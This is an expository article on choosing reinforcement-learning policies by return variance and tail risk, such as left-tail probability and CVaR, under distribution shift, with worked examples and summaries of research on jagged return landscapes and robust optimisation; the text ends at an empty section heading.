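# Variance and tail risk as criteria for choosing policies under distribution shift

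## What spread and tail mean when a policy is chosen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, in many small updates that should raise the reward.

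A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish, and its return is the total reward over its T steps, G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Many algorithms also use a discount factor just below 1 to make later rewards count for less. The return is a random variable that can differ between rollouts, because the environment may contain chance events and the policy may choose its actions partly at random. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only the mean return, so two policies with the same mean count as equally good even if one of them fails outright in about one rollout in ten.

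Someone who must deploy one of those policies may want a further reason for choosing, particularly if conditions will change. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy learned, or passed its tests, and those in which it operates. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five parts of the process that can change. A walking robot might start on a slope instead of a level floor (the initial state), receive blurred camera images (the observation), have a motor that carries out commands too weakly (the implementation of the policy), meet slippery ground (the dynamics) or face a new scoring rule (the reward). An ordinary training update also changes the policy, but Wibowo and colleagues do not automatically count that as a shift. In the benchmarks and experiments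 they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which part had changed, so a robot that copes with slippery ground may still fail with blurred images.

### Four kinds of spread

Papers on this subject use "variance" for at least four quantities. The simplest is rollout spread, which is how much returns vary across many runs of one fixed policy in one environment. All of that variation comes from chance in the environment and in the policy's choice of actions.

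Post-update spread is the standard deviation of a policy's return after one more training update, taken over random draws of training data. To measure it, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, apply a single update to a trained policy with parameters θ, record the return, go back to θ and repeat with a fresh draw. Each post-update return is R(u(θ, X)), where u is the update rule, X is the random draw and R gives the return for a set of parameters. In their main analysis, the policy and the environment are both deterministic and each measured rollout begins from the same state, so the rollout spread is exactly zero. The returns of some policies still varied widely after single updates. In an environment with chance events, each updated policy's return also depends on chance in its one rollout, so the experimenter has to average several rollouts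 per update to separate post-update spread from rollout spread.

Spread across training runs is a property of the training algorithm, not of any single policy. To measure it, an experimenter repeats the whole training process with different random seeds (the numbers that start the computer's random number generator) and compares the average returns of the resulting policies. Researchers use this spread to judge whether an improvement in a method is real. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calculates that at the run-to-run spread measured in the guide, a researcher needs about 16 seeds for each of two methods to detect a difference of 5 percentage points, and about 99 to detect 2 points. The guide warns against using any other spread in this calculation, including the variation between successive checkpoints of one run.

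Spread across environments is measured by holding the policy fixed and changing the conditions. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested policies for a four-legged robot in eight simulated settings not used in training, with altered dynamics, contacts, sensor noise and terrain. This kind of spread is the closest to distribution shift, but its value depends on which environments the tester chooses, unlike spread across rollouts or seeds, which come from a random process that anyone can sample again.

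A low value on one of these scales implies little about the others. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman et al., 2019) compared five algorithms on simulated robot-control tasks, with 30 training runs per task and 30 rollouts of each finished policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, and SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. But both ranked relatively poorly for reliability across rollouts of the finished policies.

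Spread across training runs can also depend on test conditions, though the evidence here comes from predictive models rather than policies. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports models that differed in little more than their random seed and performed alike on familiar data, but diverged under stress tests. The pattern is not universal. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, the average standard deviation was 2.0% on familiar data and 2.6% on shifted data, excluding two datasets with small test groups. The gap may have stayed small because each WILDS dataset supplies several training domains and a shifted validation set for choosing between models.

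Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) measure spread and tail separately in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They trained 25 agents for each experiment to measure consistency across runs, then ran the final policies for 1,000 episodes to measure their worst results. They write that earlier studies in their field had reported only the mean reward over rollouts and its variance.

### Measuring the spread and the tail

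Each of the four kinds of spread gives a distribution of returns, and the same formulas apply to all four. Three invented policies illustrate what the formulas measure. Policy A returns 100 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Policy B returns 80 nine times in ten and 180 otherwise. Policy C always returns 30.

The variance of a return X is Var(X) = E[(X − μ)²], where E is the average over the return's distribution and μ = E[X] is the mean. The standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance. Policies A and B both have a mean return of 90. A lands 10 above the mean with probability 0.9 and 90 below it with probability 0.1, so its variance is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900 and its standard deviation is 30. B lands 10 below the mean with probability 0.9 and 90 above it with probability 0.1. Squaring removes the sign of each deviation, so B has the same variance and standard deviation as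 A. Mean and variance therefore give no reason to prefer B, which sometimes returns 180, to A, which sometimes returns 0.

Skewness keeps the sign by using the cube: E[(X − μ)³] / σ³. It is −2.67 for A, whose long tail lies on the side of low returns, and +2.67 for B. For C it has no value, since σ is zero. Rahn and colleagues used skewness but found the number hard to interpret, and they introduced the left-tail probability (LTP) to replace it:

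LTP(X) = P[0 ≤ X < ½ · mode(X)]

The mode is the most common return. Rahn and colleagues measure from the mode because a policy may rarely produce its mean return (A's mean is 90, but it never returns 90). A's mode is 100 and one return in ten falls below 50, so its LTP is 0.1. B and C both have an LTP of 0. LTP does not depend on how far below the threshold a return falls. If A's bad return were 49 instead of 0, its LTP would still be 0.1, but at 50 it would drop to 0. The formula also assumes that returns are not negative.

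Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does weigh failures. It is the average of the worst share α of returns:

CVaR(X; α) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

Here q(u) is the u-quantile, the lowest value that the return is at or below with probability at least u. CVaR comes from finance, where *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) defines it under another name and with the sign reversed, so that losses are positive. The estimate from n rollouts is the average of the lowest nα returns. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 0 for A, 80 for B and 30 for C.

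The choice of α determines whether A or B ranks higher. A's CVaR rises from 0 at α = 0.1 to 50 at α = 0.2, 80 at α = 0.5 and 90 at α = 1, where CVaR is the mean. B's stays at 80 until α reaches 0.9. B is ahead for α below one half and A for α between one half and 1. For α below one seventh, even C beats A. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that CVaR changes continuously with α and that a smaller α never gives a more favourable figure. A small change in α therefore cannot make CVaR jump, although it can reverse a close ranking.

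Many papers on reinforcement learning, including those of Chan and colleagues and Bates and colleagues, write CVaR in a shorter form, as the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile. For smooth distributions the two forms agree. For lumpy ones they may not. At α = 0.2 the quantile of A is 100, every return is at or below 100, and the short formula gives 90, although the worst fifth of A's returns averages 50. A robot that either falls or keeps walking has returns of just this lumpy kind. Zeng and Dixit use a third form that avoids the problem:

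CVaR(X; α) = the largest value, over all numbers η, of E[η − max(η − X, 0)/α]

For A at α = 0.2, the best η is 100, which gives the correct value, 100 − (0.1 × 100)/0.2 = 50. This form needs no sorting, and a training algorithm can adjust η and the policy together in small steps.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Variance | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 30 | 30 | 0 |
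| Skewness | −2.67 | +2.67 | none |
| LTP | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| Semi-variance (downside) | 810 | 90 | 0 |
| Gini deviation | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR deviation at α = 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

### Other measures of variability

The last four rows of the table are among the nine measures of variability compared in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes these from risk measures such as CVaR by the effect of adding a constant to every return. Adding 50 raises CVaR by 50 but leaves a measure of variability unchanged. A measure of variability must also be zero for any constant return, so C gets a perfect score on all nine, as would a policy that always returned −30. Minimising variability alone is therefore not sensible, and the usual objective, E[X] − λ · Var(X),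 subtracts a penalty from the mean, where λ sets the weight on variance.

The effect of the variance penalty depends on the units of reward. With λ = 0.05, A and B each score 90 − 45 = 45 and beat C's 30. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so A and B now score 900 − 4,500 = −3,600 and C wins with 300, although the policies are the same. The Gini deviation, half the average gap between two independent returns, grows only tenfold, so the ranking does not change. Luo and colleagues also found that penalties based on variance made training updates unstable, partly because squared returns enter the calculation, while Gini deviation and CVaR deviation (the mean minus CVaR) performed consistently across their tests.

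Variance, standard deviation, Gini deviation and the average distance from the mean or from the median all treat a windfall the same as a failure of equal size. The interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, excludes both extremes, which is why Chan and colleagues pair it with CVaR. It is zero for all three policies here, despite A's failures.

Semi-variance averages only the squared shortfalls below the mean, and semi-standard deviation is its square root. These and the lower-tail form of CVaR deviation are the one-sided measures of variability. They distinguish A from B, but gains still affect them by raising the mean from which shortfalls are measured. If B's occasional 180 became 1,000, its mean would rise to 172 and its semi-variance from 90 to about 7,618, even though no return had got worse. CVaR at α = 0.1 would stay at 80 and LTP at 0. The interquartile range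 would also stay at 0, but it excludes A's failures.

### The question at issue

A policy with little spread or a good lower tail appeals to anyone who wants to avoid bad surprises under the test conditions. Rahn and colleagues also suggest that, at a given level of return, a practitioner will likely prefer the policy with the lower post-update spread or LTP because it may better tolerate further updates and possibly unexpected disturbances in deployment. Supporters of CVaR make a related argument about environments whose dynamics differ from those of training. Does choosing a policy for low spread or a good tail protect it against later training and changed conditions?

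## The case for policies whose close neighbours perform alike

A policy's parameters rarely stay fixed. Training changes them many thousands of times, and an engineer who stops one update later deploys a slightly different network. Rahn and colleagues therefore argue that the returns after small changes to a policy's parameters represent its performance better than the single return at its exact parameters. This is the reason to prefer, at equal mean return, the policy with the lower post-update spread or left-tail probability (LTP).

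The support for this preference gets weaker as the promised benefit gets larger. For one further update, the benefit follows almost from the definition, since post-update spread measures how much performance varies after one update. Over many updates, the policy moves into neighbourhoods that the measurement did not cover. Rahn and colleagues present protection in deployment only as an intuition. They write, "Intuitively, such a policy may correspond to a safer behavior", and add that it can "possibly" deal with other unexpected perturbations. None of their experiments changes the robot or its surroundings.

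### Measuring 600 neighbourhoods

Rahn and colleagues call the mapping from a network's parameters to its return the "return landscape". Each point is one setting of the parameters, and its height is the return that setting earns from a fixed starting state. A noisy neighbourhood is a region where tiny changes to the parameters lead to very different returns.

The policies came from three widely used algorithms. TD3 trains a deterministic policy and uses the lower of two learned estimates of future return to reduce overestimation. SAC adds a bonus for keeping actions random during training, which encourages exploration. Both learn from a store of past experience. PPO collects fresh data with its current policy and limits how far each update can shift the policy's choices.

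The main tasks used four simulated robots in Brax, a physics simulator: the four-legged ant, the one-legged hopper, and the two-legged runners walker2d and halfcheetah. Rahn and colleagues trained each algorithm from 20 random seeds and saved 10 checkpoints (copies of the network) from each run. That gave 200 policies per algorithm and 600 in all.

Each checkpoint received 1,000 independent single updates, each with a new batch of data, and every updated policy ran once for 1,000 time steps with no randomness in its actions. For TD3 and SAC, each batch held 256 stored steps of experience. For PPO, a randomly perturbed copy of the policy collected new data each time. One set of 600 policies needs 600,000 rollouts, and the whole study used millions.

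Computing LTP requires the most common return, but exact returns almost never repeat, so they sorted the returns into 100 bins of equal width and took the midpoint of the fullest one.

Policies with similar mean returns had very different standard deviations, skewness and left-tail probability (LTP). In the worst cases, roughly 10% of updates produced a policy with less than half the usual return, so someone who stopped training after one more update would have about a 10% chance of ending up with such a policy. The mean return is a poor indicator of this risk, because policies with hardly any left tail can have the same mean.

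The same pattern appeared on all four Brax robots and, for TD3 and SAC, on five tasks with a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid. In three TD3 runs each on the ant and walker2d, the tails also stayed long when rollouts began from other states the algorithm had visited instead of the fixed starting state. The paper gives PPO's training length as 60 million steps, but the appendix lists checkpoints only up to about 6 million, so the PPO policies may all come from early in training.

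### How one update makes a robot fall

A policy could get a low return after an update because it has become slightly worse at everything, or because it works as before until it fails. To find out which, Rahn and colleagues randomly picked 10 TD3 policies per task from those with an LTP above zero. From each policy's neighbourhood they took one successful rollout, with a return within 10% of the mean, and one failing rollout, with a return below half the mode. They then compared the two rollouts' cumulative reward at each time step.

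In nearly all the pairs, the two rollouts earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. In walker2d, the robot fell and the episode ended. In halfcheetah, where episodes do not end early, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered and returned to its earlier rate. Hopper and ant showed the same pattern. The sample contained only policies already known to fail after some updates, so it does not show how common these failures are.

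Rahn and colleagues conclude that some policies "exist on the edge of failure". A slight change in the actions pushes the robot out of its stable gait, and it cannot return to it. This finding is more useful than the spread alone because it connects a statistic about parameters to the robot's visible behaviour.

Rahn and colleagues drew 10,000 updates for each of two hopper policies trained with SAC that had similar returns. The policy in the noisy neighbourhood hopped with a curved body, a gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, and its post-update returns had a thick left tail. The other policy hopped upright, which could be slower but was very steady, and its post-update returns stayed close to their mean. Anyone deploying one of these policies on a real robot would probably choose the upright one for its gait alone. However, this comparison relies on watching the gaits. Rahn and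 colleagues published recordings of similar contrasts in other tasks, but they did not score gaits for stability across all 600 policies.

### Why the landscape is jagged

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped average reward around trained PPO policies in 27 common environments, from simple balancing tasks to Atari games. They also measured reward along the policy gradient, the direction in which a training algorithm estimates that reward will rise fastest. In almost every environment they occasionally found what they called cliffs, where reward held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. Reward often changed much faster along the gradient than in random directions. Random noise of the same size might therefore miss the worst drops, which is a good reason to measure spread with real training updates, as Rahn and colleagues later did.

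To test whether the cliffs were an artefact of plotting, Sullivan and colleagues chose 12 checkpoints next to a cliff and 12 others. A cliff had to cut reward by at least half within a short distance, and by at least a quarter of the full range of rewards seen in that environment. They trained briefly from each checkpoint with PPO and with A2C, an older algorithm that does not limit its updates as PPO does. In all eight combinations of learning rate and data per update, A2C lost reward at the cliff checkpoints, by 0.3% to 8.5% on average, while at the other checkpoints it gained reward in seven of the eight.

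PPO's average reward changed by no more than 0.4% at either kind of checkpoint. Sullivan and colleagues take this as evidence that PPO avoids cliffs. But PPO also gained almost nothing where there was no cliff, so its updates may have changed the policy very little. Some settings were deliberately poor, chosen so that the updates would reach the cliff. The experiment therefore shows that cliffs can do harm, but not how often they do so in well-tuned training.

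Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) proposed chaos as a cause in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*. In a chaotic system, two almost identical states drift apart exponentially, although both remain within fixed bounds. If they start a distance δ apart, the distance after t steps is about δ·exp(λt), where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. Small differences grow when λ is positive.

A small change to a policy's parameters has the same effect as a small change of state, because it alters the first action slightly and the difference then grows. Suppose the change has size δ, and count two trajectories as unrelated once they are a distance of about 1 apart. They reach that point after ln(1/δ)/λ steps. With a discount factor γ, the reward still to come is then worth about

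γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) / (1 − γ) = δ^a / (1 − γ), where a = −ln γ / λ

When a is below 1, the difference in return shrinks more slowly than the parameter change that caused it. The landscape's slope then has no finite limit as δ goes to zero, and the landscape can be fractal, meaning rough at every magnification. For γ = 0.99, the most common choice, −ln γ is about 0.01. With λ = 0.1, a is about 0.1, and a parameter change one thousandth the size can still produce half the difference in return.

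Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how rough the landscape can become. They give an example that reaches this limit, but not every chaotic task does. For instance, a task with constant reward has a flat landscape however chaotic its dynamics are.

They tested the idea by adding random noise to the parameters and measuring how the variance of the return changed with the size of the noise. On a smooth landscape, noise one tenth the size gives one tenth the standard deviation. An inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, behaved almost exactly like that. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaos, the estimated exponent was 0.43, so noise one tenth the size would reduce the standard deviation only by a factor of about 2.7. The hopper's landscape looked nearly straight at γ = 0.8 and jagged throughout at γ = 0.99. These policies had random parameters and no training, but the results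 suggest that an engineer cannot count on smaller updates to reduce post-update spread in proportion. Rahn and colleagues found something similar around a trained hopper policy, where a noisy neighbourhood looked much the same after each of two magnifications.

The theory does not strictly cover the measurements by Rahn and colleagues. It concerns discounted returns over an infinite horizon, whereas they add up undiscounted rewards over 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues note that the landscape is provably smooth if the horizon is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. In practice the distinction may matter little, because a smooth landscape can still be very steep. At λ = 0.05, a difference would grow by a factor of exp(50), about 5 × 10²¹, over 1,000 steps if nothing stopped it, and no training update is small enough for the landscape to look smooth at that steepness.

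Trained policies do create chaos of this strength. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured λ for policies trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. All three produced chaotic motion on the walker and cheetah tasks. λ was zero on the same tasks when the controller took no action, so the chaos came from the trained policies and not from the robots' bodies alone. The SAC and TD3 policies were stable on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

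Young and Pugeault attribute the difference to the reward. The simple tasks reward holding the system in one place, whereas the standard reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso and leaves the limbs free to drift. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) later measured λ between 0.04 and 0.21 for SAC on six walker and humanoid tasks, all above the threshold of 0.01 for γ = 0.99. They then fine-tuned the policies with a new reward for staying close to one successful trajectory in every observed dimension. On the humanoid walking task, λ fell from 0.19 to 0.003 and the task reward rose from 920 to 940, so for that robot, at least, walking well did not require chaos. The results for PPO were less consistent, and its λ rose slightly on one walker task.

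It is surprising that training by small steps works on landscapes this rough. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, explain it by the random noise that many algorithms add to actions. Averaging over this noise smooths the landscape that the algorithm climbs. Too much noise can erase a narrow peak, and the roughness returns as the noise shrinks. Rahn and colleagues ran their updated policies without action noise, so they saw the unsmoothed landscape. That landscape is the relevant one for a robot that will act without noise, but a policy that keeps some randomness in deployment might show less spread.

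Chaos is also a reason to judge a policy by many returns instead of one. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) proves that the distribution of returns can change smoothly from one state to the next even where single trajectories diverge. The proof needs some randomness in the environment and fails for a fully deterministic chaotic system. In Rahn and colleagues' measurements, the only randomness is in the update, so the theorem supports the general approach but doesn't cover their case.

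Post-update spread also depends on the updates themselves. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured this spread again for PPO on the four Brax robots, with 10 seeds each. They suspected that updates become erratic when the critic, which predicts future return and so steers each update, does not track the returns that updated policies actually earn. They also tried a version of PPO that predicts a whole distribution of returns and penalises high kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails, in that prediction.

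| Task | Correlation of critic and return (PPO) | Post-update spread (PPO) | Post-update spread with kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 105.5 | 77.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 264.6 | 413.2 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234.3 | 57.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.20 | 799.4 | 196.1 |

Walker2d fits the suspicion, with the weakest correlation and by far the largest spread. Halfcheetah has the strongest correlation but the second-largest spread, though the comparison is rough because the robots' returns are on different scales. The penalty reduced spread on three robots while keeping returns comparable, with a reduction of about 75% on walker2d, but it increased spread on halfcheetah. An algorithm's designer can therefore influence post-update spread without changing the task, but not yet reliably. Jabs and colleagues looked for a substitute measure because measuring the spread directly takes a lot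 of computation.

### From updates to deployment

Chaos theory gives the conjecture about deployment a firmer basis than intuition. Wang and colleagues derive the same exponent, −ln γ / λ, for the return's sensitivity to changes in the policy's parameters and to changes in the starting state. A policy with a small λ should therefore tolerate both a training update and a slight push. If low post-update spread is a sign of small λ, choosing a policy for low spread also gives some protection against small disturbances to the robot.

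Young and Pugeault ran a trained SAC policy on a walking task and changed the torso's initial angle by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps, the robot's motion had diverged from the original run, and the total reward varied significantly. An ordinary sensor's error can easily be larger than this change in angle.

The argument has gaps. Low spread can come from small updates or a good critic as well as from a small λ. The exponent describes very small disturbances, while many changes in deployment are large from the start, such as a motor that delivers half its usual force. A new scoring rule changes the return without disturbing the motion. The argument is therefore strongest for sensor noise, slight pushes and small errors in the starting position, and has little bearing on other kinds of distribution shift.

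A recent theorem makes a related idea precise for agents built on large language models. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), a policy counts as robust if random perturbations rarely push its return more than a set amount below the average. The training procedure accepts an update only if the expected improvement is large compared with how much that improvement varies across perturbations:

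expected improvement ≥ √( (1 − β)/β × variance of the improvement )

By a standard inequality, this keeps the probability that a perturbed policy gets worse at or below β. According to the theorem, a sequence of such updates can lead to a robust policy if β is small enough and the initial policy already has a small variance of return in all but a negligible set of cases. The theorem guarantees robustness only to the kind of perturbation used in choosing the updates. The conjecture of Rahn and colleagues goes further, because it extends robustness to one kind of perturbation (training updates) to other kinds that nobody has sampled.

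### Where the measures fit badly

Rahn and colleagues also tested their method on four Atari games, Qbert, Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout and Seaquest, with five PPO runs per game and again 1,000 updates for each policy. In most cases the returns varied considerably relative to their mean, so game-playing policies can also be sensitive to single updates. But the distributions had different shapes from those for the robots, and Rahn and colleagues acknowledge that LTP does not necessarily describe them well. A likely reason is that a walking robot has one normal result, walking to the end, and falls give much lower returns. A game can end at many different points, so its scores may have no single normal value from which to measure a tail.

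Rahn and colleagues also acknowledge that a uniformly bad policy can have a perfect LTP, as the invented policy C did. A low λ can mislead in the same way, because a policy that has never learned the task can still be very stable. On the humanoid walking task, Young and Pugeault measured a λ of only 0.012 for PPO, against 0.19 for SAC, but PPO earned a reward of 28 and SAC earned 920. The argument therefore depends on comparing policies with equal mean return, and without that condition the advice to prefer quiet neighbourhoods would favour policies that fail.

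Standard deviation treats gains like losses, so it penalises a policy for having neighbours that perform much better. *Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Exploration of Sparse Parameter Space* (2025) maps the parameter space around training checkpoints on five simulated robots and finds that better policies often lie nearby, where training passes close to them without reaching them. A checkpoint near such a policy may have a large post-update spread because some updates improve it a great deal. LTP ignores those gains, so it is the better measure when the concern is failure. However, Rahn and colleagues used CVaR in their rule for rejecting harmful updates, and CVaR also accounts for how bad the failures are.

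## The case for judging a policy by its worst outcomes

Small changes to a policy's parameters give only indirect evidence of how it will perform in new surroundings. The argument for conditional value at risk (CVaR) is more direct. CVaR is the average of a policy's worst returns in testing, and it exactly equals the lowest mean return the policy could have after a certain kind of distribution shift. A tester can therefore measure CVaR to learn how far that kind of shift could lower the policy's mean return, without simulating the shift.

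### A tail average is a worst-case mean

Suppose that deployment produces the same returns as testing, but with different frequencies. Each return gets a weight w, the factor by which its probability changes. Weights cannot be negative, and they must average 1 so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. The mean return after the shift is E[wX]. If no return may become more than 1/α times as likely, then

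CVaR(X; α) = the lowest value of E[wX], over all weights with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

This is the dual form of CVaR. It holds because an opponent minimizing the mean would give the maximum weight, 1/α, to the worst return, then to the next worst, and so on. Once the worst fraction α of returns has this weight, its new probability is α × 1/α = 1, so no probability remains for the better returns. The new mean is therefore the average of the worst fraction α, which is the definition of CVaR.

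A short calculation confirms that no other weights do more damage. For any number η and any permitted weights,

E[wX] = η − E[w(η − X)] ≥ η − E[max(η − X, 0)]/α

The inequality holds because w never exceeds 1/α and because dropping the negative values of η − X can only increase the subtracted term. Zeng and Dixit compute CVaR by maximising the right-hand side over η, so no permitted reweighting can bring the mean below CVaR.

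Policy A returns 100 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 90. At α = 0.25, the opponent can make any return at most four times as likely. It raises the chance of a 0 return from 0.1 to 0.4, which leaves a 0.6 chance of 100 and lowers the mean to 60. Policy B returns 80 nine times in ten and 180 otherwise, so its mean is also 90. The most the opponent can do to B is remove the chance of a 180 return, which lowers the mean to 80.

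The dual form also makes the choice of α a judgment about how much more frequent bad outcomes could become. Policy B overtakes A when α is below one half, because a shift can then more than double the frequency of A's failures. Policy C overtakes A only when failures can become more than seven times as common.

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) relates the same idea to hidden subgroups. Suppose a quarter of a robot's test rollouts took place on ice and a customer then uses the robot only on ice. The icy rollouts get a weight of 4 and all others a weight of 0, so the robot's mean return for this customer cannot be lower than its CVaR at α = 0.25. This is true even if the tester never recorded which rollouts were icy. *DORO* (2021) applies this to training data with unlabelled groups, and its method needs to know only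 the smallest group's share of the data.

### Changing the dynamics instead of the returns

A policy makes many decisions in a row, and a shift usually changes what happens at each step. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connected CVaR to changes of this kind. They imagine an opponent who multiplies the environment's transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to the next, by some factor at each step. The product of these factors along any trajectory may not exceed a budget. According to their result, the worst mean within a budget of 1/α equals CVaR at α. (They work with costs instead of returns, which only reverses the signs.)

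With a budget of 4, the opponent can quadruple the probability of one event or double the probabilities of two. Suppose a robot crosses an icy floor twice, slips with probability 0.1 each time and falls only if it slips on both crossings. The chance of a fall is 0.01, and the opponent can raise it to 0.04. If the opponent could quadruple the probability of a slip on each crossing, to 0.4, the chance of a fall would be 0.16.

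Some methods apply CVaR afresh at each step, which allows the worst to happen every time. Chow and colleagues consider such methods very conservative for this reason. Another drawback, which Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, is that the resulting score can depend on when rewards arrive, and not only on the distribution of their total. However, step-by-step criteria are much easier to optimise.

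Chow and colleagues also tested policies on altered maps. An agent had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and at each step it had a 5% chance of moving to a random neighbouring cell. They optimised two policies on the same map, one to minimise mean cost and the other to minimise CVaR at α = 0.11. They then ran each policy 20 times on each of 20 altered maps, in which every obstacle had an even chance of moving by one cell. The mean-cost policy failed in more than 120 of its 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was about 4% higher.

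The theorem does not strictly cover this test, because the altered maps do more than reweight the old trajectories. An obstacle in a new place causes crashes in cells where no crash could happen before. Caution about one kind of error protected the agent against a similar kind, probably because a route with room for a random sideways step also has room for an obstacle that is one cell out of place. This result comes from only one small simulated world.

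The algorithm that Chow and colleagues proposed for finding the best CVaR policy later proved faulty. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample with two states and three actions, in which the algorithm chooses an action with a predicted CVaR of 100 and a true CVaR of 0. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced such errors to how the algorithm splits the budget between steps. They also found a decision problem in which no single policy of the kind the algorithm produces is best at every starting risk level, and they advise training a separate policy for each level of interest. The fault does not affect comparisons of finished policies, because a policy's CVaR can be calculated from its recorded returns without the algorithm.

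### When variance is enough

CVaR limits how much any single return's probability can grow. We can also limit the overall size of a shift, measured by the chi-squared distance ρ = E[(w − 1)²], which is the average squared change in the weights. This distance is zero when nothing changes and grows when a few returns become much more common or many become slightly more or less common.

With this limit, the worst-case mean depends on the variance. Because the weights average 1, the mean after the shift is

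E[wX] = μ + E[(w − 1)(X − μ)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term cannot be lower than −√(ρ · Var(X)). It reaches that value when each weight falls in a straight line as the return rises:

w = 1 − √ρ · (X − μ)/σ

The worst mean within distance ρ is then μ − √(ρ · Var(X)), as long as none of these weights is negative. The highest return has the smallest weight, so the formula is exact only when √ρ ≤ σ/(highest return − μ).

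A and B both have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30. A's highest return is only 10 above its mean, so the formula holds for A up to ρ = 9, where failure becomes certain. B's windfall is 90 above its mean, so the formula holds for B only up to ρ = 1/9, where the opponent has removed every windfall.

| Distance ρ | Variance formula | Worst mean of A | Worst mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
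| 1/9 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

At ρ = 0.04, the worst shift raises A's chance of failure from 0.10 to 0.16 and lowers B's chance of a windfall from 0.10 to 0.04. Both means fall to 84, so the two policies are equally exposed to small shifts, as their equal variances indicate. At ρ = 1, A's mean falls to 60. The formula also gives 60 for B, but B never returns less than 80, so its mean cannot fall below that. Variance is therefore a good guide to the damage from small shifts, while the lower tail is a good guide when shifts are large.

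Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derived the formula and the condition on the weights, and bounded the formula's error. In the notation used here, if returns span a range M, the largest possible drop in the mean lies between √ρ · σ − Mρ and √ρ · σ. For A and B, where M is 100, this puts the drop between 2 and 6 at ρ = 0.04. At ρ = 1 the lower limit is negative, so it gives no information.

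In that paper they wanted to allow for sampling error, not for a change of conditions. A sample of n observations differs slightly from the population it is drawn from, and they shrink the permitted distance in proportion to 1/n. For 1,000 rollouts the distance is only a few thousandths, well within the formula's range for A and B. Collecting more data does not shrink a change of climate or customer, so to allow for such changes their 2018 paper keeps the distance fixed.

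The link between variance and small shifts often holds approximately for smooth measures of distance between distributions other than chi-squared. This is because most such measures behave like chi-squared when the distributions are close, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains.

For larger shifts, even the chi-squared limit leads to a tail measure. A formula in the 2018 paper by Duchi and Namkoong, rewritten for returns, gives the worst mean at any distance:

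worst mean = the largest value, over all numbers η, of η − √(1 + ρ) · √E[max(η − X, 0)²]

Only returns below the threshold η affect the subtracted term. For B at ρ = 0.04, the best η is 240. Every return is below 240, so the windfalls count as well as the ordinary returns, and the result depends on the variance. At ρ = 1, the best η is 80, and the windfalls no longer matter. The formula for CVaR has the same structure but averages the shortfalls without squaring them.

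Low variance does provide some protection for the tail. If no weight exceeds 1/α, the chi-squared distance cannot exceed 1/α − 1, and therefore

CVaR(X; α) ≥ μ − σ · √(1/α − 1)

For a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, this guarantees only that CVaR at α = 0.1 is at least 0. A's CVaR is exactly 0, while B's is 80. If the standard deviation were 3, the guaranteed minimum would rise to 81. So at this mean, a very small standard deviation ensures a good tail, but a moderate one allows either a good tail or a bad one.

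### Which shifts the guarantee covers

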